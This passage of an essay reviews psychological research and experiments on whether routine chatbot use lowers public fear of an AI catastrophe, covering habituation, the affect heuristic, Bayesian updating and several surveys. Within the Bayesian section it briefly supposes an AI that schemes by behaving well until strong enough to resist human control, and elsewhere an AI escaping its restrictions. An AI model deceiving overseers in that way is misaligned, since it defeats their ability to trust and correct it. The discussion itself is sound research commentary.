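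Marta might also count on other people to keep control of AI. Dolan reports that 45% of participants in the German survey chose human control and oversight as the most important aim in governing AI, more than chose any other aim. Marta learns very little from her daily use about how well companies and governments are controlling and overseeing AI.

Familiarity is the most likely of the three to carry over to a future AI system, because that system may share its name, its maker and much of its technology with the assistant. A few years of using chatbots can make AI feel like an old technology. That use doesn't add to what scientists know about controlling a more capable system, but a user may assume that a product on sale to everyone must be well understood.

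In August 2025, Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans, 93% of whom used generative AI, to see what users do learn about the risks. Each participant imagined using a fictional chatbot called Waso in one of 24 situations, such as looking for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Some suggested what might go wrong. Others read what had gone wrong (the recipe contained a cereal with nuts) and judged how likely something similar was to happen in real life.

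When participants were asked to name a failure themselves, about 27% of answers described hallucination, in which the chatbot makes something up, and 28% described other kinds of poor output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or problems with how developers collect and use data, though non-users mentioned the data problems more often than users did. Li and colleagues conclude that people are more alert to failures they experience directly than to those that start with a system's design or release.

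A loss of control over AI would probably start with design or release too, long before a user saw a strange answer. Regular users could therefore feel that they understand AI failures when most of what they know is about bad answers. The survey doesn't show whether this applies to catastrophe, because none of the 24 situations involved an AI takeover and most cast the participant as an ordinary user. The participants were also unusually experienced with AI.

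Most participants thought the failures and harms they considered were likely, but tended to rate physical harms, such as injury or death, as less likely than other kinds. One said they had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a friend with a nut allergy, because "It could be life and death". This person has good reason to expect no harm because they would avoid the dangerous use, but people can't rely on that kind of caution when others impose the hazard.

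An earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that their own participants gave higher ratings because realistic situations make risks easier to believe. Daily use exposes people to many wrong answers from chatbots but to no situation in which AI ends humanity, so it could make everyday harms more believable without making catastrophe less abstract.

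### Present harms and extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether alarm about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

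In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans used ten-point scales to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was in the next ten years, and how large its impact would be. They rated AI as less capable of causing existential risks than present harms, and existential risks as less likely, but they expected both to have a similar impact. A factor analysis also separated people's answers about existential risks from their answers about present harms.

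The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on how people judged present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 of a point, but the evidence for this effect was weaker in the third. People who become less worried about present harms may therefore not become less worried about extinction either. The experiments didn't test whether chatbot use has that effect, and reading five headlines is very different from a year of using chatbots.

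In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes the respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. But ratings of capability, likelihood and impact don't measure dread. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 can also truthfully call it unlikely within ten years.

### Two readings of the same experience

Suppose Marta has a chatbot check 20 invoices every month. In January it gets eight wrong and apologises each time she points out a mistake. By December it gets two wrong. She might conclude that a polite program that still misreads invoices could hardly overpower humanity. Or she might notice that its errors have fallen by three-quarters in a year, and that the same improvement next year would leave one mistake every two months.

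Experimental evidence suggests that a pleasant manner reassures people. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people used a financial support system with different degrees of human-like design. The more human-like designs increased both trust based on the system's perceived competence and trust based on feeling, and this trust lowered perceived risk. A friendly manner doesn't make financial advice sounder, so people can be reassured by something that has no bearing on safety. The experiment tested a financial tool, and the effect has not yet been shown to extend to fear of catastrophe.

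Whether AI's mistakes reassure Marta depends on how she imagines a catastrophe. If she thinks it would take an AI that outwits everyone, each misread invoice is a sign that such an AI is far off. The same mistake is a warning if she thinks people will hand a power grid or a weapon to software that doesn't work properly. Some of Li and colleagues' participants took a middle view, that AI makes mistakes but is safe enough with a competent user. That is sensible for invoices, but it assumes the user stays in charge.

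The main evidence that improvements in AI alarm people is Carlsmith's observation that many became more worried after trying GPT-4. This effect is plausible, because people trying a new model can see within minutes capabilities that they could only read about in arguments about future AI. But someone who starts using a chatbot now may find it impressive without realising how fast it has improved, because they never saw the older, worse versions. Someone who has used chatbots since 2022 has watched that improvement happen. Two people with the same habits today could therefore have seen different evidence about where AI is heading.

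If chatbot use reassures some people and alarms others, an average can hide both effects. Suppose ten people all rate their fear of AI catastrophe at 5 out of 10, and after a year of use, five have moved to 4 and five to 6. The average is still 5, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that chatbot use had no effect. She would also need to check whether the ratings had spread apart, and ask people whether they had mostly noticed the chatbot's mistakes or its progress.

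## What repeated harmless experience does to fear and judged likelihood

In most of her chatbot sessions, Marta sees neither an impressive new ability nor a memorable mistake. She asks for a draft, gets one and closes the window. If the habituation claim is right, hundreds of these uneventful sessions should make her less afraid of an AI catastrophe and lead her to think one is less likely.

Psychologists have studied several processes through which repeated harmless experience with chatbots could make people less afraid of AI catastrophe. Habituation and mere exposure change how people feel about something. People use that feeling to judge how risky it is, which is called the affect heuristic. Learning about rare events from experience can also make people act as though a disaster were less likely than it is.

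### How a response fades and returns

When a bell rings, a cat may turn its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less and less, even though it hears the bell as well as before. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, which gives this example, notes that the bell still produces the same electrical activity in the early stages of the cat's auditory system.

Thompson and Spencer drew up the standard list of habituation's features in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues updated it in *Habituation revisited* (2009). Their definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes any decline in response caused by tired senses or muscles.

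According to Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, which summarises the 1966 list, the response usually falls along a negative exponential curve. Suppose Marta's unease about her chatbot starts at 10 and each session removes a fifth of what is left. It falls to 8 after one session, 6.4 after two and about 1 after ten, so the next ten sessions can remove only about one more point. If unease fades like this, someone who has used a chatbot for three years will be barely calmer than someone who has used one for three months.

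Responses also fade faster when the stimulus is weak. Slight awkwardness about talking to a machine should therefore disappear sooner than real terror.

If the stimulus stops for a while, the response tends to recover. Marta might feel some of her old unease after six months without a chatbot, though it should fade faster once she starts using one again. Rankin and colleagues added long-term habituation to the list of habituation's characteristics, so some of the effect may last through a pause.

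A new stimulus can also bring back the response to the old one, which psychologists call dishabituation. After a mouse runs past, the cat may turn towards the bell again the next time it rings. Dishabituation would occur in Marta if she read about an AI-guided weapon and became uneasy again about the chatbot that drafts her emails. If she became afraid only of such weapons, she would have learned about a new danger. Polls about AI in general, such as those that recorded rising worry in September 2026, can't distinguish between the two.

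The disturbing stimulus also loses its effect with repetition, according to the list in *Learning in Plants*. This resembles Scott Alexander's fear that each new AI incident will unsettle people less than the last.

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) explains that habituation can spread from one stimulus to similar ones, but can also depend on the setting in which it developed. Marta could be relaxed about a chatbot at her desk and still flinch at a robot on her doorstep. An AI catastrophe resembles her chatbot even less, so habituation may not spread that far. If it did, it would weaken a feeling or a reflex without giving her a reason to change her estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

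### Liking what is familiar

Repeated encounters with a thing can also improve a person's attitude to it, as Zajonc (1965) proposed in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person is able to perceive the thing, so no reward is necessary.

Some of Zajonc's evidence came from counting words. The 1968 version of *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* reports that "better" is used five times as often as "worse", "fresh" 12 times as often as "stale", and "sweet" almost seven times as often as "sour". These counts can't show that repetition causes liking, since people may talk more about things they already like. Zajonc therefore varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols, which nobody could have sought out for their meaning. The ones people saw more often gained more pleasant associations. Later researchers found the effect in several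 cultures and species, and even for things people didn't know they had seen.

Two details from Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* limit how much mere exposure could change attitudes to AI. The effect is most likely when people don't already have a negative attitude, so it should work better on someone indifferent to AI than on someone who already fears it. The first few exposures also have the most effect, and many people who have avoided chatbots have seen them in adverts, at work and over a friend's shoulder, so they may already have had much of the effect.

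Using a chatbot involves more than mere exposure, because its results also affect how people feel about it. Marta may come to like a chatbot because it regularly saves her an hour, or dislike it, however familiar it is, because it keeps embarrassing her in front of clients. Even if she likes it, she can still fear it, just as someone can love the sea and be afraid of drowning.

### From usefulness to safety

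Usefulness can make a technology seem safer even when it doesn't affect safety. In reality, riskier activities tend to have greater benefits, because people rarely tolerate a very dangerous activity that offers them nothing. But people tend to see riskier activities as less beneficial. For example, they see antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and fairly safe, and cigarettes as very risky and not very beneficial.

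Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, while people who disliked it did the reverse. They proposed that people judge an activity's risk from their overall feeling about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) called this shortcut the affect heuristic in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* ("affect" means a good or bad feeling). But participants in the 1994 study might instead have subtracted benefits from risks and reported the balance, whether the question was about risks or benefits.

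Finucane and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by hurrying people. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some had about five seconds per rating, and others had as long as they liked. If people rely on feeling when they have no time to think, time pressure should strengthen the link between low risk and high benefit. For each item, the researchers correlated risk and benefit ratings across participants. The correlations averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others.

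213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, then rated them again. One paragraph praised nuclear power's safety record without discussing its benefits. It lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

The habituation claim requires that perceived benefit also affect perceived risk, and it did. Students who read that a technology was highly beneficial judged it less risky on average, for all three technologies. However, reading that nuclear power or food preservatives offered few benefits did not make them seem riskier. Perhaps a helpful chatbot can make AI seem safer, while a disappointing one leaves fear unchanged.

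Individual students' ratings were less consistent than the averages. The paragraphs changed the intended rating in only half of 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication in two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between risk and benefit judgments for three technologies.

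The affect heuristic plausibly explains how the convenience of a chatbot could lower people's estimates of danger, as the habituation claim holds. But these participants rated how "risky" things were, and such ratings mix how frightening a hazard is with how likely it is to cause harm. The effect on judged likelihood alone could be smaller. The time-pressure study also suggests that the effect could depend on how people are asked. Someone rushing through an online poll may answer a question about extinction based on her feelings about ChatGPT, then give a different answer when she has time to think.

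### Disasters too rare to meet

People treat an unlikely event differently depending on whether they have read about it or learned about it from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed this with 100 students in Israel. In one of six problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points.

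Half the students read the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice for real money. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points. Each gap was in the direction expected if experience leads people to give rare events too little weight, though one of the six could have been due to chance.

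One reason was that students didn't explore for long. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected went on to take the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Small samples lead more people to underestimate the chance of a rare event than to overestimate it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source where the rare event has a 10% chance on each draw. About 285 people will see it exactly twice, the expected number, and 323 will see it more often. The other 392 will see it once or never, and will probably think it rarer than it is.

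Students also gave too much weight to their most recent draws. The later half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so even someone with a long memory and an accurate idea of the odds may neglect it when choosing.

Researchers have argued about how much of the gap comes from the samples themselves. Fox and Hadar suggested that people weigh what they have seen normally but have seen too few rare events, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino look for underweighting that unlucky sampling can't explain. The answer makes little difference for human extinction, because no living person has experienced it and a longer sample wouldn't help.

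Learning from experience therefore fits the part of the habituation claim about judged likelihood better than getting used to a stimulus does. But Hertwig and colleagues inferred the weights from students' choices, not from the probabilities they stated, so Marta could still tell pollsters that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% while voting, saving and planning as though it were 1%.

Her earlier attitude wasn't obviously right either. When people only read about a small risk, they tend to make choices as if it were larger than it is. Before 2022, most people knew about dangerous AI only from films and articles, so some of the calming effect of using chatbots could be a correction of exaggerated fear. But experience can also make people too calm. In later experiments, people chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to start with the sure loss, but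 after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, a short run of good luck led them to switch to the gamble, even though they knew the odds.

### Near misses that people count as successes

Some good outcomes are near misses, which Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* as events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In an abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, they report that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take more risks.

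Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their studies, which Newswise describes in *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had a near miss chose less insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane by luck were also less willing to evacuate when another threatened. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistakes as the general public.

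In an account on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, the researchers say they believe a near miss changes how dangerous an event's consequences seem, but not how likely people think the event is. For example, someone who has stayed home through three hurricanes unharmed may know the forecast for the next one and still not feel in danger.

Most chatbot sessions are not near misses, because a request for a polite email could not have ended in disaster. A much better example is an AI system that escapes its restrictions and happens to do little damage. Users who hear about such an escape may conclude that escapes are harmless, although nobody knows how much of the outcome was luck.

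This appears to conflict with the evidence from Slovic's group that small accidents can alarm people who see them as warnings. The difference may depend on whether people think safeguards or luck prevented something worse. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. It also mentions that the researchers treat "resilient" near misses as a separate kind. That label would suit an incident in which people think safeguards prevented something worse.

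### How much a harmless year should change an estimate

Some reassurance from experience is reasonable, and probability theory can show how much. For example, Marta gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, then uses AI assistants for a year without harm. How much she should lower her estimate depends on how much more likely a harmless year would be if no catastrophe were coming than if one were.

Suppose assistants are certain to be harmless at this stage if no catastrophe is coming, and 95% likely to be harmless if one is. The second figure is high because the feared system is a future one, far more capable than the assistant on her screen. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

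(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.095 / 0.995 ≈ 9.5%.

The numerator is the chance that a catastrophe is coming and assistants are harmless anyway. The denominator is the total chance of harmless assistants, 99.5%. Marta was almost sure to have a harmless year whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so having one should barely change her estimate.

Now suppose that she makes a mistake. She imagines that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, each use has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of setting it off. By her reasoning, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses unharmed in a doomed world is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. Her estimate becomes

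(0.10 × 0.368) / (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 3.9%.

Her estimate has now fallen by more than half over the same year. By this reasoning, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 9.1% after 100 uses and at about 1 in 200,000 after 10,000, so she could become nearly certain that humanity is safe just by asking for more recipes.

She is mistaken because the uses aren't independent and don't test what she is worried about. Many of them test the same model on similar requests, so the thousandth harmless answer adds very little to the first 999. And if a catastrophe began when a company gave a much more capable system control of its own servers, her email drafts would be unaffected until then.

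Marta can learn more about the assistant itself. If each use carried an independent 3 in 1,000 chance of harming her personally, there would be a 95% chance of her being harmed at least once in 1,000 uses. After 1,000 harmless uses of the same kind, she can be fairly confident that the danger per use is lower than 3 in 1,000. This is a good reason to keep using the assistant, but it is almost no evidence about a different system.

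The 9.5% figure assumes that today's assistants would be harmless on most routes to catastrophe. Someone who rejects that assumption should lower her estimate further. In 2022, a person might have believed that any AI able to hold a fluent conversation would soon turn on its users if it was ever going to. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, and only a 50% chance that assistants would seem harmless for a year if catastrophe was coming. After a harmless year, she should lower her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 5.3%. If she had put the chance of a harmless year at 10% instead of 50%, her estimate should fall to 1.1%. Her experience has refuted one story about how the catastrophe would begin, and she is right to be reassured to the extent that her fear depended on that story.

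A year in which AI agents handled money, wrote software and ran unattended without causing harm would be better evidence of safety than a year of chatbots answering questions, because the agents would have had more chances to do something dangerous. But an AI planning to resist human control could behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so good behaviour should do little to reassure people who expect such an AI to look harmless.

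Assistants are also not certain to be harmless in a safe world, because they could cause plenty of trouble without a catastrophe following. If the chance of harmless assistants were only 90% in a safe world and 95% in a doomed one, perhaps because a scheming AI takes care to behave well, a harmless year would raise Marta's estimate slightly, to 10.5%.

Joe Carlsmith's point about predictable changes of mind also applies. In the original example, an assistant had a 0.5% chance of causing harm during the year. This could happen only if a catastrophe was coming, so harm would have raised Marta's estimate to 100%. Her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 10%, which is her starting estimate. If she expected her estimate to be 3.9% after a year of ordinary use, with no comparable chance of it ending up much higher, something other than evidence would be changing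 it.

### Whether familiarity made people accept nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was an early chance to test whether people become more accepting of a new technology as they get to know it. Polls in the 2000s found that few Americans knew much about it, but that those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that support would grow as knowledge spread, a prediction known as the familiarity hypothesis.

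Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the familiarity hypothesis in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with about 1,850 Americans. Some received balanced information about the risks and benefits, and others received none. If the hypothesis were right, those who received the information should on the whole have become more favourable to nanotechnology.

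Kahan and Rejeski (2009) explain in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that information about nanotechnology divided people according to their values. Compared with people of similar outlook who had read nothing, those who valued individual freedom and social hierarchy saw more benefit than risk, while those who valued equality and community saw more risk than benefit. Although about 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, 90% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

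People in the experiment who said they were familiar with nanotechnology were also much more likely to hold individualistic and hierarchical values. Braman, Kahan and Slovic concluded that these values lead people both to like nanotechnology and to learn about it, which could explain the poll results even if familiarity didn't cause the liking. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the experiment, says that commentators who relied on the polls confused cause and effect.

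Selection of this kind could also make chatbot users look calmer than non-users. But participants in the experiment read information once, rather than using a product for months and finding that nothing bad happened. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that learning more reduces worry than against habituation through use.

A related experiment by the same group suggests that the kind of use may matter. When the researchers emphasised consumer goods made with nanotechnology, individualists saw more benefit and people with egalitarian and communitarian values saw more risk. Emphasising its use to monitor pollution reversed the pattern. When they presented nanotechnology as protection against something alarming, such as arsenic in drinking water, people tended to think the technology itself was riskier, seemingly because the threat made them anxious about the technology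 too. Similarly, a chatbot that helps Marta spot fraud could make her more nervous about AI, even if it works every time.

### Living next to a reactor

People who live near a nuclear plant fit the habituation claim better than chatbot users do. They see the plant every day for years, usually without incident, and that same plant could have an accident, whereas chatbot users get used to one system and fear another. If long harmless exposure reduces dread anywhere, it should do so among people who live near a plant.

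Surveys have often found more support for nuclear power among people living near plants than among the wider public. But residents differ from other people in ways unrelated to getting used to a reactor. Some work at the plant or are married to someone who does. Others benefit from the taxes it pays or the customers it brings to their shops, which the affect heuristic predicts would make it seem safer. Most importantly, people have some choice about where they live, so those who most fear a plant may live elsewhere.

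Suppose a nuclear plant opens in a town of 1,000 adults, and 400 of them are afraid of it. Over ten years, half of the frightened residents move away. Two hundred newcomers replace them, but only 40 of these are afraid, because people who fear reactors rarely move near one. The town now has 240 frightened adults, so the share who are afraid has fallen from 40% to 24%, although nobody has changed their mind.

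Researchers would get better evidence from a panel study that began before a plant opened and kept following residents who moved away. They could also study people who had little choice about living near the plant, such as tenants housed there by a local authority.

Chatbot users can quit much more easily than homeowners can move. Someone frightened by a chatbot can delete her account the same evening, and she will appear as a non-user in a survey the following year.

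## Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot

When researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot, those who fear AI can't choose to be in the non-user group. Very few experiments have done this and also asked about AI as a danger to humanity. The largest took place in Britain in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment on how using generative AI affects people's views on job risk and social policy. The polling company YouGov provided a sample of 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 of them to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

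Participants improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work. They also judged how persuasive they found two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from an American law school admission test. The top 10% of each group earned a bonus. The median participant took about 28 minutes to complete the whole survey.

Right after the tasks, all participants answered questions about AI on five-point scales. The researchers calculated the share who agreed with each statement or, for the two statements about jobs, called it likely. The table shows this share for the control group, who worked without ChatGPT, and how much higher or lower it was in the ChatGPT group. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the appendix.

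| Statement | Control group | Difference in ChatGPT group (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 | −16.3 to −4.1 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 | −14.2 to −2.4 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 | 3.1 to 14.5 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 | 1.4 to 13.6 |
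| AI or another machine will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 | −7.4 to 2.0 |
| I will lose my job because others are better with technology | 9.2% | +0.2 | −3.3 to 3.7 |

About 49% of the control group saw AI as a serious threat to humanity, compared with about 39% of the ChatGPT group. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 1,000 experiments. Haslberger and colleagues tested ten outcomes, which raises the probability of finding at least one such gap by chance, but only to about 1 in 100.

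The result surprised the researchers, who had preregistered the prediction that people who used ChatGPT would become more negative about AI and more afraid of losing their jobs.

Perceived job risk did not change on average, but it fell among women and rose among men. Among women, 13% of the control group and 7% of the ChatGPT group expected to lose their job to someone with better technological skills. Among men, the figures were 8% and 10%. On the threat question, the drop was similar for men (10 points) and women (11 points). It was 16 points among people outside professional and managerial jobs and 6 points among professionals and managers, though a difference of that size between subgroups could be chance.

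Other analyses of the data give similar results. The drop is 11.5 points after adjusting for age, sex, education and income, and 10.0 points after excluding people who used ChatGPT at least once a week.

A revised version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage against the machine?* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. Its abstract keeps the finding about job risk but no longer mentions more positive attitudes to AI, and instead emphasizes that people who used ChatGPT were more supportive of policies such as retraining. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), an account of the published study, still reports that the ChatGPT group felt more positive about AI and was less keen on restrictions. The exact figures for the threat question come from the 2024 version.

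### What the ten-point gap could mean

For the habituation claim, the main weakness is the threat question. People say whether they agree rather than estimate a probability, and they can take "a serious threat to humanity" to mean mass unemployment or widespread fake news. Like Marta, they can also become calmer without thinking a catastrophe is any less likely.

Counting only agreement also makes it hard to tell how far people moved. Someone who went from "agree" to the middle of the scale counts the same as someone who went from "agree" to "strongly disagree", while someone who went from "strongly agree" to "agree" doesn't count at all. The ten-point gap could come from many people near the middle shifting slightly or from a few people changing their minds completely.

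Participants answered the threat question only after the tasks, so some of the gap could come from the control group becoming more alarmed. The researchers had just told that group not to use a tool that might have helped them win a bonus, which could make AI seem more powerful or more suspect. In a pre-test, the researchers tried a control group that heard nothing about AI, but they dropped it because its answers were worse and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway.

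Participants may also have answered to please the researchers. Both groups knew that the study was about generative AI, but the researchers encouraged only one group to use ChatGPT, and its members could easily have guessed that the researchers hoped for praise of it. The researchers expected the opposite, so they are unlikely to have nudged people towards this result, but participants could still have guessed wrong. The answers about jobs are slightly reassuring, because participants who wanted to flatter AI could have said that it didn't threaten their jobs, and on average they didn't. But only 19% of the control group expected a machine to replace them, so there was less room for that figure to fall.

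Some participants may also have let ChatGPT answer the threat question for them. At the end of the survey, participants were asked to describe in their own words what mattered most about AI and jobs. Haslberger and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had probably written 37 of the answers in the ChatGPT group and one in the control group. If ChatGPT also answered the threat question for all 37 people, and none of those answers agreed that AI was a serious threat, that alone would lower the group's figure by about 3.6 points, roughly a third of the gap.

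None of these objections seems strong enough to explain the whole gap, so the tasks probably did make people more relaxed about AI, at least for a few minutes. There was no follow-up to show whether they still felt that way the next day, but the control group offers a rough clue. Among those who used ChatGPT less than once a week, 51% saw AI as a serious threat. Since the figure for the whole control group was 49%, it must have been about 43% among weekly users. Months of weekly use therefore went with a gap of about 8 points, slightly smaller than the gap after a single set of tasks. These numbers are imprecise, and people who chose to use ChatGPT weekly may have differed from the others to begin with. But if every session permanently lowered the share who saw a serious threat by ten points, hardly any regular users would still have been worried.

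The written answers suggest two reasons why the tasks might have calmed people. Most participants who used ChatGPT found it useful, and under the affect heuristic, people tend to see useful things as safer. The ChatGPT group also wrote slightly more than the control group about the limits of current AI, and slightly less about job losses and retraining. These two explanations lead to different predictions for newer models. A 2026 model would be at least as useful for improving an email but would show fewer limits, so if people relaxed because ChatGPT seemed unimpressive, the effect should now be smaller or even reversed. Most participants probably weren't using the best model available at the time, since 84% of the account holders YouGov had identified that spring had free accounts.

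The experiment excluded people who had never used ChatGPT, who made up 82% of the 34,211 people YouGov had asked. Haslberger and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, because complete beginners would feel more of a "wow" effect. Beginners may be more amazed, but amazed people can also become frightened, as Joe Carlsmith noticed when people first tried GPT-4. The people who feared AI most were also unlikely to open an account in ChatGPT's first months, and mere exposure tends to improve attitudes less among people who start out hostile.

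### Ten minutes of conversation

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports a June 2023 experiment with questions more closely related to catastrophe. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recruited 402 US adults online and randomly assigned some to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before taking a survey. The others went straight to the survey. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Replika and Anima, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Replika and Anima are apps that people use mainly for companionship.

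"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys or takes over the world. According to Hedrih, people completed the study's p(doom) scale by rating how much they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. They didn't estimate a probability, and statements like this combine how much people fear a takeover with how likely they think it is.

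The chat seems to have made little difference to people's attitudes to AI. In *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, the AI vendor OwnYourAI summarizes the paper and reports no significant change. The average p(doom) score was 3.40 out of 7, and people who had chatted were less interested in talking to a chatbot again. A vendor's summary is a weak source, though another experiment found something similar.

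In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues studied 220 people in April 2023, when many still had little or no experience of chatbots. Some had a short conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and others had none. The conversation affected "local" sentiments but not "global" ones about AI as a whole. This counts against the second step in the habituation claim, that comfort with one product spreads to AI in general.

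These results don't necessarily contradict the British one, because the experiments were small. A fall from 49% to 39% agreement corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in people's underlying opinion. If the groups were the same size, an experiment with 402 people would miss a shift that size about a quarter of the time, and one with 220 people would miss it about half the time.

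How people used the chatbot may also matter. The British participants used ChatGPT for work, while the Americans chatted, some of them with an AI companion. If AI seems safer because it is useful, finishing a difficult task with it should reassure people more than small talk does. An experiment could test this by giving half the users a task and letting the other half chat about whatever they like.

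*Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) compared about 20 students before and after a lesson in writing instructions for ChatGPT. Afterwards, the students saw AI as less of a threat, both in practical terms and to human identity. The study could not isolate the cause. Teaching people about AI's limits could have this effect without any chatbot use, and some students may have wanted to show that they had learned something.

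### Five weeks of daily use

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. In July and August 2024, they asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters, such as stress at work or a difficult relationship. Another 60 people used the internet and AI as they normally would. The daily sessions added up to about six hours, roughly twelve times as long as the British survey.

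Chandra and colleagues screened 547 people, invited 240, and divided them into groups that were similar in gender, mental health and previous AI use. They mention random assignment only when explaining how they balanced previous AI use. The groups started out similar on most measures, but the daily users were less satisfied with AI and found it less helpful, which left more room for their ratings to rise. About a quarter of participants dropped out, but the groups remained balanced.

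Attachment to AI rose by 61% among daily users and by 28% in the comparison group. Daily users also came to see AI as much more empathetic. One participant cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT at the end of the experiment.

Participants' attitudes to AI in general hardly changed. Chandra and colleagues measured these with a standard questionnaire whose negative half covers the presumed dangers of AI. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, which uses the same questionnaire, gives "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous" as an example item. Over the five weeks, negative attitudes changed by almost the same percentage in both groups. The difference was 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to 5.0. For someone who starts at 3 on a five-point scale, that interval covers about 0.2 points in one direction and 0.15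 in the other.

So a large calming effect is unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected, partly because about 38% of the comparison group already used AI more than once a week. The experiment therefore tested the effect of using a chatbot more, and for more personal conversations, rather than the effect of starting to use one. The researchers also deliberately recruited lonely people and people with mental health conditions, who may respond differently from people using a chatbot for office work.

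Still, people grew so attached to a chatbot while thinking AI about as dangerous as before. If comfort with a product spread easily to AI in general, some sign of it might have shown up here. The differences between the groups also didn't detectably grow from week to week, which gives little support to the idea that attitudes keep shifting as harmless conversations continue.

Chandra and colleagues asked people every week about their reasons for using AI, dependence on it, attachment and interest in other people, but never how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how much it frightened them or how it ranked against other problems. Their final survey listed ten possible harms from AI, all of them personal, such as seeing less of friends and family. The closest they came to asking about dread was whether people feared for the future because of their own reliance on AI, and someone could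 answer yes because she could no longer write a letter by herself.

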